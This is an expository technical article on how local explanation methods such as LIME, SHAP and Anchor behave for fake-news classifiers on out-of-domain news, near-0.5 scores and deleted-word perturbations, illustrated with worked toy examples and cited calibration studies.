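# Local explanations of text classifiers on out-of-domain news

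## How local explainers work and what counts as unfamiliar news

A fake-news classifier is a program that labels a news text, usually as "fake" or "real", and gives a probability for that label. Developers train it on thousands of labelled texts. Most modern classifiers combine weak evidence from so many words that nobody can tell why a text got its label by inspecting the program. Local explainers are methods that try to explain a single prediction. Most of them give each word in the text a score, called its attribution, for its part in the result. The scores usually appear as highlights in the article, with one colour for words that pushed the prediction towards "fake" and another for words that pushed it towards "real".

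Suppose a team trains a classifier on American political news from 2016 and then runs it on health stories from 2020. The political articles are in-domain because they come from the same kind of source as the training data. The health stories are out-of-domain, and the difference between the two is called a domain shift. The classifier will still label every health story, and the explainer will still highlight words, because neither has a built-in way to withhold output. Whether a reader can rely on the highlights depends on how the explainer produces them.

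### Five explainers on one headline

In an invented example, a classifier gives the headline "Shocking Senate leak" a 0.80 probability of being fake. Its confidence, the probability it gives its predicted label, is therefore 0.80. With two labels, confidence cannot drop below 0.5, where the classifier favours neither. The headline's three words can be kept or deleted in only eight combinations, so a small table can show the classifier's output for each one.

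| Words left in the headline | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|
| Shocking Senate leak | 0.80 |
| Shocking leak | 0.90 |
| Shocking Senate | 0.60 |
| Senate leak | 0.30 |
| Shocking | 0.70 |
| Senate | 0.30 |
| leak | 0.40 |
| none | 0.40 |

"Shocking" adds 0.3 to the classifier's score on its own, and "Senate" subtracts 0.1. "Leak" has no effect by itself but adds 0.2 when "Shocking" is also present. Most of the disagreement between explainers comes from interactions like this, because there is no obvious way to divide the 0.2 between the two words.

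Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME deletes random sets of words to make many altered copies of the text, called perturbations, and runs the classifier on each copy. It gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Then it fits a simple linear formula, the surrogate model, to the classifier's outputs, and the coefficients of that formula are the attributions. In the notation of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, LIME picks the surrogate *g* that minimises

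$$L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the classifier, *L* is the squared error between *f* and *g* over the perturbed copies, π is the proximity weight and Ω is a penalty on complicated surrogates.

For the headline, the surrogate is fitted to each of the eight versions once, with the weight halved for every deleted word and no penalty. The fit gives +0.43 to "Shocking", +0.13 to "leak" and −0.10 to "Senate". With the constant term of 0.31, these add up to 0.78, slightly below the classifier's 0.80, so the surrogate is only approximate even at the headline it is meant to explain. The choice of weighting also changes the coefficients, even though the classifier stays the same. "Leak" gets 0.10 if all eight versions have equal weight and 0.18 if each deletion cuts the weight to a tenth.

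This method has some theoretical support. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), Mardaoui and Garreau proved that with enough perturbed copies the coefficients converge to values given by an exact formula, and that these values are meaningful when the classifier is linear or a simple decision tree. They left more complex models, including the neural networks now common in fake-news detection, to future work.

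eli5's *TextExplainer*, part of a Python library for inspecting models, follows the LIME recipe with its own components. By default it makes 5,000 distorted copies and trains a logistic regression on counts of words and of neighbouring word pairs. Its contributions add up on the log-odds scale, which is why a single one can be far larger than 1. It also reports how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier on fresh distorted copies, using a proximity-weighted accuracy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities lie apart (0 is a perfect match). The surrogate learns to imitate the classifier's outputs and never sees the true labels. A perfect score here is no evidence that the news story is fake.

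SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, takes its arithmetic from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Add the words to an empty headline one at a time, note how much the probability moves when each word arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. As a formula, for a text of *M* words,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

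where *S* runs over all sets of words that leave out word *i*. Three words can arrive in six orders. In three of them "Shocking" comes before "leak", and "leak" then adds 0.2; in the other three it adds nothing. Its average is 0.10. "Shocking" gets 0.40 and "Senate" −0.10, and together they lead exactly from the score of the empty headline, 0.40, to the full 0.80. Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that combine it with two further properties: absent words get zero, and a word whose contribution grows never loses attribution. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all of this.

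A real article has far too many word combinations to try, so practical versions of SHAP use samples. Kernel SHAP, for instance, fits a LIME-style regression with a special set of weights. In the strict definition, SHAP's starting point, or base value, is the classifier's average output over a chosen collection of texts, before any of the article's words are taken into account. The choice of collection matters for an out-of-domain story. If the collection is the training data, the attributions describe how the story differs from training news rather than from a blank page.

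Anchor (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) returns an if-then rule instead of scores. *A Sea of Words* (2022) analyses the method for text. The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each word of the text. It estimates each candidate's precision, which is the share of perturbed copies containing the rule's words that keep the original label. If no candidate reaches the target, say 95%, the search adds another word to the best ones. If several reach it, the search prefers the one that covers the most copies. The classifier labels all four versions of the headline that contain "Shocking" as fake, so the rule is "if 'Shocking' appears, the label is fake". It labels only half of the versions with "leak" as fake, and the rule leaves that word out. Anchor uses only the label, so the explanation does not reflect the difference between outputs of 0.60 and 0.90.

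Integrated Gradients, from a 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, needs access to the inside of a neural network. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. The method starts from an empty input, fades the real text in gradually, and at each step measures the gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as each number changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the standard path from the empty input *x′* to the text *x* as a straight line. The attribution for one number is then

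$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

and a word's attribution is the sum over its numbers. If a half-faded word counts for half in the invented classifier, "leak" has a gradient of 0.2α at point α on the path, which averages to 0.10. That matches SHAP, but only because the toy formula is so tidy. A real network can respond to half-faded words in ways that correspond to no readable text.

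Correctly run attribution methods give "leak" a score of 0.10, 0.13 or 0.18 for the same headline, or omit it. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Faithful, plausible, stable

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier actually used, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. In fake-news detection, faithful explanations can be very implausible. ISOT, one of the most popular training corpora, pairs 21,417 Reuters articles labelled real with 23,481 articles labelled fake from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, removed it, trained simple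 word-weighting classifiers on the remaining text, and examined the heaviest weights. "Said" and the names of weekdays counted towards real, while "video", "featured image" and "getty" counted towards fake. A faithful explanation of such a classifier would highlight "said" and "getty", even though an editor would find that silly. An explanation that highlighted "hoax" and "conspiracy" would look much more convincing but could be quite wrong about what the classifier used.

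The TextExplainer tutorial shows how hard it can be to notice that an explanation is unfaithful to the classifier. Its classifier sorts newsgroup posts into four topics and gives a post about kidney stones a probability of 0.995 of belonging to the medical group. Deleting six important words, including "kidney", "medication" and "pain", lowers the probability to 0.376, so those words did matter. The tutorial then switches to a classifier that reads fragments of four or five characters instead of whole words. The highlights still make sense at first sight, and the surrogate still agrees with the classifier on about 92% of distorted copies, weighted by proximity, even though the classifier works differently. According to the eli5 documentation, a good fit can simply mean that the distorted copies were too similar. These were in-domain forum posts, so the failure can occur without a domain shift.

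Most researchers also delete words to estimate faithfulness. They measure how the classifier's confidence changes when they remove the highest-ranked words (comprehensiveness) or keep only those words (sufficiency).

Stability is a separate property. A stable explainer gives nearly the same attributions when it is run again on the same text or on a trivially edited version. LIME, TextExplainer and sampled SHAP all depend on random draws, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Stability alone does not make an explainer good, since a tool that always highlighted the first word of every article would be perfectly stable.

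### Kinds of shift in news

News can be unfamiliar because of its topic, publisher, genre or period, or because its labellers followed a different policy. Most studies change all of these at once. Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, treat each of ten datasets as its own domain and say that their design cannot separate these causes.

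Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, tried to separate several kinds of shift within one collection of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers between 2017 and 2022. For each kind, they trained a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa-v3 and compared its scores on familiar and held-out articles. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labelling. The classifier scored 0.46 with a random split, so it was not very good even without a deliberate shift.

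Unseen topics lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.38, and unseen publishers lowered it from 0.48 to 0.37. A change in political leaning lowered it much more, from 0.56 to 0.19, when a classifier trained on left and centre publishers was tested on right-leaning ones. New vocabulary does not by itself make news unfamiliar to a classifier. When Verhoeven and colleagues held back every article about COVID-19, with all its new terms, the score rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46. They suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else.

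The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers do worse on news from a different period. Verhoeven and colleagues kept the publishers the same and found that scores fell from 0.46 to 0.33 on other years, though they suspect that differences between the yearly editions of the data explain part of the fall. Verma sorted ISOT by date and found almost no loss, but that corpus covers only about three years, during which Reuters kept the same house style.

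Genre is the kind of text, such as an article or a tweet. ISOT texts average 415 words, while those in LIAR, a collection of fact-checked political claims, average 18. Dell'Oglio and colleagues report that classifiers consistently do better when trained and tested on the same genre, but their own figures are mixed. DeBERTa trained on celebrity articles averages an F1 of 0.68 on articles and 0.55 on posts and short claims. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are fake with the share of fake texts that get flagged; 1 is perfect.) But when trained on COVID-19 posts, it scores higher on articles (0.48) than on posts and claims (0.43).

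A change in labelling policy does not show in the text. Two of the datasets in the Dell'Oglio comparison count satire as real, while Verhoeven and colleagues put satire publishers in the unreliable class. A classifier could give a satirical article the same label for the same reasons and be right in one study and wrong in the other. An article's correct label can also differ when one dataset labels whole publishers and another labels individual articles, since unreliable sites also print accurate stories.

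### How far classifiers fall on another dataset

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the problem, including those by Verma and Dell'Oglio and colleagues. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained the language model BERT on one dataset at a time and tested it on others. Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, trained on NELA, a large collection with publisher-level labels, and tested on links shared on Facebook that professional fact-checkers had judged individually. The table also includes FakeNewsNet and Kaggle, two other collections with article-level labels.

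| Study | Classifier and training data | Test data | Measure | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Oglio and colleagues | DeBERTa, ISOT | other datasets, averages | F1 | 1.00 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Kishi and colleagues | BERT, ISOT | Kaggle | F1 | 0.999 | 0.354 |
| Kishi and colleagues | BERT, ISOT | FakeNewsNet | F1 | 0.999 | 0.224 |
| Kishi and colleagues | BERT, NELA 2019 | NELA 2020 | F1 | 0.787 | 0.613 |
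| Verma | DistilBERT, ISOT | other topics within ISOT | F1 | 0.9995 | 0.259 |
| Hoy and Koulouri | BERT, NELA 2020–21 | Facebook links | accuracy | 1.00 | 0.68 |

One of the worst results came from Verma's DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on unseen topics. It caught 99.9% of the fake articles, but only 15% of the articles it flagged were fake. Since 12% of the test articles were fake, it was close to calling everything fake. Part of the problem was the lower share of fake articles in the test set, as F1 rose to 0.69 after Verma resampled the set to match the original balance. Changing the balance would not fix the result on LIAR, where a random fake claim received a higher score than a random real one only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance.

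The Kaggle result of Kishi and colleagues looks like the same failure. They report an accuracy of 0.548 alongside the F1 of 0.354, which together match a classifier that gives every article the same label. The fall from NELA 2019 to NELA 2020 is smaller and harder to interpret. The labelling policy stayed the same, but the number of sources in the full collection roughly doubled and the share of fake articles in the data they used rose from 22% to 52%, so the year was not the only difference.

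Hoy and Koulouri tested on equal numbers of true and fake links, so 0.68 is only a little better than guessing. They also kept all the text on each web page, including menus and footers, which may have helped the classifier recognise the sites it had trained on. That would explain part of its perfect score on in-domain data.

Broader training data reduces the drop in performance on unfamiliar news. BERT trained on NELA 2019 scored 0.961 on ISOT and 0.671 on Kaggle. Large language models that are prompted, without training on any of these datasets, can also perform better. In the Dell'Oglio comparison, Qwen3-32B scored 0.92 on a dataset about Islamic issues, while DeBERTa, trained on the other nine datasets, scored 0.44. But prompting alone does not ensure good performance. Llama 3.2-1B, a much smaller model, classified exactly half of Hoy and Koulouri's Facebook links correctly.

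### Three questions to keep apart

All of these experiments used news or political claims, and most of the test texts were plainly out-of-domain. But the experiments measured whether the classifier's labels were still correct, not whether its explanations were still faithful or whether readers still learned anything from them. Each of these has to be tested separately, because a result for one doesn't establish the others.

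If Verma's DistilBERT labels a genuine health story fake because of the words "video" and "getty", an explanation that highlights those words is faithful, even though the classifier is wrong. The explanation is also useful, because it shows an editor that the label depends on page boilerplate. When a story really is fake, the same classifier will almost certainly label it correctly, because it labels nearly everything fake, but the highlighted words may have had very little to do with the label.

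A reader may learn very little from even a faithful explanation. Verma removed the 1,000 most heavily weighted words from a simple ISOT classifier's vocabulary and retrained it, and F1 fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. When the evidence is spread across so many words, an explanation can correctly highlight the ten most important ones and still account for only a small part of the classification.

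## What an explainer can say when the score is near 0.5

When a classifier gives an article a 0.52 probability of being fake, it barely favors that label. The arithmetic behind SHAP, LIME and Anchor only partly supports the conclusion that there is almost nothing to explain and that any words the explainer highlights are noise.

### Attributions that cancel out

SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's score and the base value, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. With a base value of 0.5 and a score of 0.52, the attributions total 0.02, however long the article is. A single attribution can still be large if others cancel it.

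For example, in an invented classifier that uses only two words, each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds *z* of "fake", and the logistic function turns the total into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A text with neither word scores 0.5, which serves as the base value.

| Evidence | Log-odds of the two words | Score | SHAP attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0.500 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
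| Conflicting | +2 and −2 | 0.500 | +0.381 and −0.381 | 0 |
| Agreeing | +3 and +3 | 0.998 | +0.249 and +0.249 | 0.498 |

In the conflicting text, the +2 word raises the score from 0.5 to 0.881 when added first and from 0.119 to 0.5 when added second. The increase is 0.381 in both cases, so the word's average attribution is 0.381. The text with no evidence has the same score and the same total attribution, but both of its attributions are zero.

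The words in the agreeing text carry more evidence than those in the conflicting text but get smaller attributions. Whichever word is added first raises the score from 0.5 to 0.953, and the other adds only 0.045. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so its average attribution is 0.249. This happens because the slope of the logistic function, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 at a score of 0.5, 0.045 at 0.953 and 0.002 at 0.998, so the same word changes the probability most when the score is near 0.5. LIME gives identical numbers here if all four versions of the text have equal weight, because with two words both methods average the same differences.

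Attributions can therefore be very large when the score is near 0.5, even larger than for a text the classifier is sure about. If the base value is 0.5 and every word pushes the score in the same direction, the attributions add up to at most 0.5 in absolute value, so 300 such words average less than 0.002 each. This limit doesn't apply when words push in opposite directions, because their attributions partly cancel. In the two-word example, the absolute values add up to 0.76.

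On the log-odds scale, SHAP gives the conflicting words +2 and −2 and the agreeing words +3 and +3, so the agreeing text now has the larger attributions. When there are several classes, Sarpong and Commey explain the score before it is converted into a probability, and eli5's TextExplainer also reports log-odds. Two correct displays can therefore differ on which of two articles contains the stronger evidence, and a reader who doesn't know the scale cannot tell why.

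The base value also matters, and it need not be 0.5. Verma's DistilBERT, trained on a roughly balanced set of real and fake articles, labelled about four in five articles on unseen topics as fake. Its base value would probably be close to 0.5 if SHAP's comparison collection were the training articles, but could be near 0.8 if the collection were the articles on unseen topics. The attributions for an article that scores 0.5 would then total roughly zero in the first case and −0.3 in the second. The second explanation would show that the article's words moved the score away from "fake", the classifier's usual verdict on those topics.

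### No evidence or conflicting evidence

Both ways of reaching 0.5 are plausible for out-of-domain news. Many simple classifiers use a fixed vocabulary, and *A Sea of Words* points out that the usual word-counting scheme gives zero weight to any word absent from the original collection. A story made up largely of new names and technical terms could leave such a classifier with almost nothing to use.

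A score near 0.5 can just as easily come from conflicting evidence. A soberly written health story with a Getty photo caption would contain both "said", which counted towards real in Verma's simple classifiers, and "getty", which counted towards fake. Such a classifier may score the story near 0.5 even though the story contains plenty of words familiar from its training data.

An editor would want to respond differently to these two stories. The story with no recognised words gives no reason to prefer either label. In the story with the photo caption, house style and page furniture push the score in opposite directions, which is useful to know even though the label is almost arbitrary. Both stories have the same score, so only the attributions or further runs of the classifier can distinguish them.

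### What happens to LIME when every output shrinks

LIME's weights do not have to add up to a particular total, so the argument from SHAP's total does not carry over. But Mardaoui and Garreau proved in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that, with enough perturbed copies, LIME's weights are linear in the classifier's output, so the explanation of the sum of two classifiers is the sum of their explanations, and doubling the output doubles every weight.

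Suppose a classifier becomes less sure of everything, so that each output keeps only a fraction *c* of its distance from 0.5. The new classifier is

$$f_c(x) = 0.5 + c\,\bigl(f(x) - 0.5\bigr) = c\,f(x) + 0.5\,(1-c)$$

Linearity lets us explain the two parts on the right separately. The part $0.5(1-c)$ is the same for every perturbed copy. A surrogate can match it exactly with its constant term, so it contributes nothing to any word's weight. That leaves

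$$\beta_j(f_c) = c\,\beta_j(f)$$

for every word *j*, where $\beta_j$ is the word's LIME weight. All the weights shrink by the same factor, and their ranking stays as it was.

This holds even for a single run with a limited number of copies. Without its small penalty on large weights, LIME computes

$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W y$$

where *Z* records which words each copy contains, *W* holds the proximity weights and *y* holds the classifier's outputs. If both classifiers receive the same copies, only *y* changes. The error that comes from the random draw of copies shrinks by *c* along with everything else, so low confidence does not by itself make the ranking noisier. Mardaoui and Garreau leave LIME's optional word selection out of their analysis, but a step that keeps the largest weights would keep the same words after shrinking.

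For the headline "Shocking Senate leak", setting *c* = 0.1 lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.53 and cuts the LIME weights to a tenth: +0.043 for "Shocking", +0.013 for "leak" and −0.010 for "Senate". SHAP's attributions also shrink to a tenth, because each is a weighted sum of differences between outputs. Deleting the top words likewise lowers confidence by only a tenth as much.

A display that always lists the top five or ten words will show the same words in the same order for both versions of the classifier. If it also scales its colours to the largest weight in the text, the two pictures will be identical, even though one explains a confident prediction and the other a near tie. The list can rank the words correctly by importance, but it doesn't show how much any of them matters. Showing the score, the base value and the weights on a fixed scale would fix this. For LIME, the surrogate's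 constant term can be used in place of the base value.

Uniform shrinkage is an idealisation. A real change of domain can remove the effect of some words and leave others as strong as before, which changes the ranking. The derivation shows only that a low score does not by itself change the ranking.

Two sources of uncertainty also do not shrink as the weights get smaller. The first is randomness in the classifier. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) reports that the language model GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer 95.4% of the time when run twice on the same prompts. If a classifier's probabilities also vary between runs, that variation can be larger than weights of 0.01. The second is LIME's proximity setting, which Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose. In one of their examples, the weight of the word "came" was negative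 at a narrow setting and positive at a wider one. Saying that words conflict is a claim about the signs of their weights, so it is worth checking that the signs stay the same when the setting changes.

### Anchor near the boundary

Shrinking the headline classifier's outputs toward 0.5 has no effect on Anchor, because Anchor uses only the labels and every output that was above 0.5 stays above it. At a score of 0.53, Anchor gives the same rule as at 0.80, "if 'Shocking' appears, the label is fake", with the same perfect precision.

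Anchor has trouble when perturbed copies of an article often cross the decision boundary. In the default text version, each word outside the candidate rule has an even chance of being removed from a copy. If half the article's words favour "fake" and half favour "real", a copy's label depends largely on which words remain. The rule's precision is then low, and the search has to add more words to raise it.

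*A Sea of Words* gives an approximate formula for a rule's precision when the classifier is linear. If each word occurs once and adds $w_j$ to the log-odds, and the classifier has no constant term, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{Prec}(A) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_{j \in A} w_j + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \notin A} w_j}{\tfrac12\sqrt{\sum_{j \notin A} w_j^2}}\right)$$

where *A* is the set of words in the rule and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The top of the fraction is the average log-odds of the perturbed copies, and the bottom is how widely they spread around that average. The table applies it to four invented articles of 100 different words, with the usual precision target of 95%.

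| Words for "fake" and for "real" | Size of each word's weight | Score | Precision with no words fixed | Length of rule needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | about 14 words |
| 51 and 49 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.58 | about 14 words |
| 75 and 25 | 0.004 | 0.55 | above 0.999 | any one word |
| 75 and 25 | 0.2 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | any one word |

The article with a score of 0.55 gets a one-word rule, while the one with 0.60 needs about 14 words. Rule length depends on how evenly the words divide between the two classes, and the score is only a rough guide to that. It is a better guide when the same classifier scores all the articles and the weights are similar in size, which is presumably why Anchor users associate long rules with low confidence.

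Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give an example from census records in *Anchors*. Their classifier gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to his record reversed the prediction, and the rule explaining it needed nine of the twelve available facts. They concede that such a rule shows little except that the case is near a boundary, and suggest that LIME may be preferable there. They did not test that suggestion on people, because their user study drew its test cases at random. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) reports that rules near an astronomical classifier's boundary can also become complex or apply to very few cases.

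In principle, Anchor can always find a rule, because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a rule containing the entire input has perfect precision. For a 200-word news article, that rule would highlight every word, which is about as useful to an editor as no rule at all. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the method may fail to find a suitable rule when the precision target is too strict.

*A Sea of Words* provides some contrary evidence. It trained logistic classifiers on three sets of reviews and ran Anchor ten times on each document that the classifier labelled positive. It then measured the overlap between the words in each rule and the words the classifier weighted most heavily, where 1 is a perfect match. Across all documents, the average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB film reviews. On documents with a score below 0.75, it rose to 0.82, 0.80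 and 0.59 respectively. Three neural networks showed the same pattern wherever there were enough low-scoring documents to compare.

The invented articles show why. When a classifier is very confident, almost any word passes the precision test, so Anchor picks more or less at random. When the evidence is closer, only the words with the most weight pass. The result comes from in-domain reviews, not news, and "below 0.75" includes many documents with scores some way from 0.5. Still, it contradicts the simple idea that explanations get less faithful as confidence falls. If anything, a one-word rule for a very confident prediction deserves more suspicion.

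*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor rule with precision below 1 is completely uninformative, because a tree can behave in any way and still meet the precision target. The problem disappears if precision is exactly 1 or if the trees have limited depth. A rule with 95% precision therefore supports conclusions beyond the perturbed copies only if we also assume something about how complex the classifier is.

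### Low confidence and low accuracy

A classifier's accuracy can also collapse on out-of-domain news while its confidence stays high. The classifier gives a confidence score for every article, but measuring accuracy, the share of articles it labels correctly, requires articles whose correct labels are known.

Calibration is the match between the two. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time on articles where its confidence is 0.8. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by sorting texts into groups with similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

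$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is one group, *n* is the number of texts, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Zero is perfect.

The most direct evidence from news comes from *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026). The study prompted three language models, without further training, to judge articles from three fake-news datasets. It then repeated the test on versions rewritten to disguise fake stories as CNN or New York Times pieces and real ones as tabloid stories. On one dataset, LUN, LLaMA-3-8B was right on 87% of the original articles, with a calibration error of only 0.016. Under the most damaging rewrite, its accuracy fell to 37%, well below chance. All three models' confidence on LUN stayed near 0.95 on the rewritten articles.

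Nobody ran an explainer in that experiment, but with a base value of 0.5, a confidence of 0.95 would mean that SHAP's attributions add up to 0.45 in favour of the label. The highlights would look like those for a strong and well-founded verdict, even though the classifier was usually wrong on these articles. A rule such as "ignore explanations when the score is near 0.5" would not have flagged any of these cases.

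Singh and colleagues kept the classifiers fixed and tried to keep the facts of each story fixed, so the drop is due to the rewriting. However, the rewriting was a deliberate attack, not an ordinary change of topic or publisher. Sensational and emotional rewrites raised calibration error by 0.22 to 0.40, while objective and neutral ones changed it by between −0.03 and +0.10. GPT-3.5 produced all of these rewrites, and the three models tested are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Larger current models may be less affected.

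Piccolo and colleagues tested a more ordinary shift, using social-media posts rather than news. They trained two BERT-like classifiers to recognise four emotions, then tested the trained copies on their own datasets and on others. Both classifiers were already overconfident on the datasets they were trained on. On the other datasets, average calibration error rose from 0.129 to 0.226 for one classifier and from 0.134 to 0.195 for the second.

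The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's log-odds by a constant and leaves the labels unchanged. Piccolo and colleagues found that a constant chosen on in-domain posts reduced the out-of-domain error only to between 0.10 and 0.12. Choosing the constant on labelled posts from the new domain reduced the error to 0.059, but a newsroom will rarely have labelled examples of an unfamiliar kind of story.

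Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained a BERT model to pick out the names of people, organisations and places in US company filings, then applied it to financial news. Its F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.38, but its calibration error also fell, from 0.102 to 0.071. A correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one about 92% of the time in the filings, but only 63% of the time in the news articles (chance is 50%).

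These results are compatible because calibration error compares average confidence with accuracy over groups of predictions. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 for every article is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find its mistakes. The task here was tagging names rather than classifying articles. The news test also had only 300 sentences, so the small fall in calibration error may well be due to chance. The loss of separation between right and wrong answers is much larger.

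| Study | Classifier and change of text | Change in accuracy or F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B, news articles in disguise (average of four rewrites) | −0.38 | 0.016 to 0.335 |
| Piccolo and colleagues | tabularisai encoder, other emotion datasets | −0.16 | 0.129 to 0.226 |
| Piccolo and colleagues | XLM-EMO encoder, other emotion datasets | −0.10 | 0.134 to 0.195 |
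| Zheng and colleagues | BERT name tagger, filings to financial news | −0.32 | 0.102 to 0.071 |

Confidence scores can remain useful under domain shift. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained a multilingual BERT model to separate complex from simple sentences. Its F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.67 on a small set of Spanish news sentences and to 0.68 on encyclopedia text. They conclude that ordinary confidence scores become less reliable under domain shift, but report that the scores still did well on nearly all of their measures across the languages they tested. On in-domain text, leaving out the least certain tenth of predictions raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85.

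Some classifiers give few scores near 0.5. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines a detector of machine-written Russian text, which had calibration errors of up to 0.197 on genres it had not trained on. In one test set, 253 of 752 texts had scores above 0.9999995. At that level, deleting a word that adds 3 to the log-odds lowers the probability by only about 0.00001. A deletion-based explainer that works with probabilities can therefore have almost nothing to measure when the score is near 1, a problem people expect near 0.5.

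Overconfidence also distorts the size of attributions. The encoders in Piccolo's study needed an average temperature of 2.8 to correct it. Applying that correction to the invented two-word classifier cuts the conflicting words' attributions from 0.381 to 0.171 and the agreeing words' from 0.249 to 0.198. The agreeing words then have the larger attributions, although every label stays the same. Before the correction, an article that should score 0.6 would score 0.76. Many near ties could therefore look like fairly confident predictions, particularly in an unfamiliar domain.

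### Which statements survive

When both the score and the base value are near 0.5, an explanation is misleading if it presents the article as containing a decisive reason for its label. "The classifier labeled this fake because of these three words" is a poor summary even when it is literally true. In the invented article with 51 words for "fake" and 49 for "real", deleting any three of the 51 reverses the label. There are 20,825 such sets of three, and highlighting one of them is no more justified than highlighting any other.

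A score near 0.5 can still mean that the classifier found strong evidence on both sides, and an analyst can test this by deleting words. In the conflicting pair, deleting the −2 word raises the score from 0.5 to 0.881. On a real article, the analyst can delete the words with negative attributions and check whether the score rises, then restore them, delete the words with positive attributions, and check whether it falls. If the score hardly moves in either test, the apparent conflict was probably an artefact of a display that magnifies tiny weights.

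It is harder to show that the classifier found nothing it could use, because small attributions are not enough evidence. Suppose two words each raise the score from 0.5 to 0.9 on their own, but together leave it at 0.5. Each word adds 0.4 when added first and subtracts 0.4 when added second, so SHAP gives both an attribution of exactly zero, as does LIME with equally weighted samples. These are the same attributions the words would get if neither affected the score, even though each changes it by 0.4.

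LIME and Kernel SHAP already compute the classifier's scores on perturbed copies of the article, and these scores can help explain why the original score is near 0.5. If they all stay close to 0.5, the article probably contains no evidence that the classifier can use, provided that the classifier treats text with missing words the same way as ordinary news.

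## How deleting words creates a second shift

A classifier probably treats text with missing words differently from ordinary news. LIME makes copies of an article and, on average, removes about half of the distinct words from each. A 400-word article becomes roughly 200 words of broken sentences, which ordinary training corpora don't contain. The classifier therefore has to label unfamiliar text even when the original article is in-domain. When the article is out-of-domain, the deletions add a second shift to the existing one.

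LIME, SHAP and Anchor all compute explanations from damaged copies of a text, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency use such copies to check explanations. Some implementations replace each deleted word with a placeholder instead of closing the gap. The first round of training for BERT-like models includes placeholders, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that it usually hides only 12% or 15% of the words, while removal tests hide up to 100%. Later training on labelled texts, which normally contain no placeholders, may also erase what the model learned about them.

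### One headline, two effects

Suppose an invented classifier gives the headline "Officials said the vaccine is safe" a 0.30 probability of being fake.

| Version | Change | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Officials said the vaccine is safe | none | 0.30 |
| Officials the vaccine is safe | "said" deleted | 0.55 |
| Officials said the vaccine safe | "is" deleted | 0.45 |
| Officials agreed the vaccine is safe | "said" replaced | 0.40 |

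Comparing each shortened headline with the original gives "said" an attribution of −0.25 and "is" −0.15, so both words seem to count towards "real". But the classifier might add 0.15 to the score of any ungrammatical text, perhaps because the fake articles in its training data were badly edited. In that case, "is" would not be evidence for "real", and "said" would account for only 0.10 of its 0.25. The two deletions are consistent with both explanations. In the last row, the headline stays grammatical and the score rises by only 0.10, which supports the second explanation, but only if "agreed" is itself neutral.

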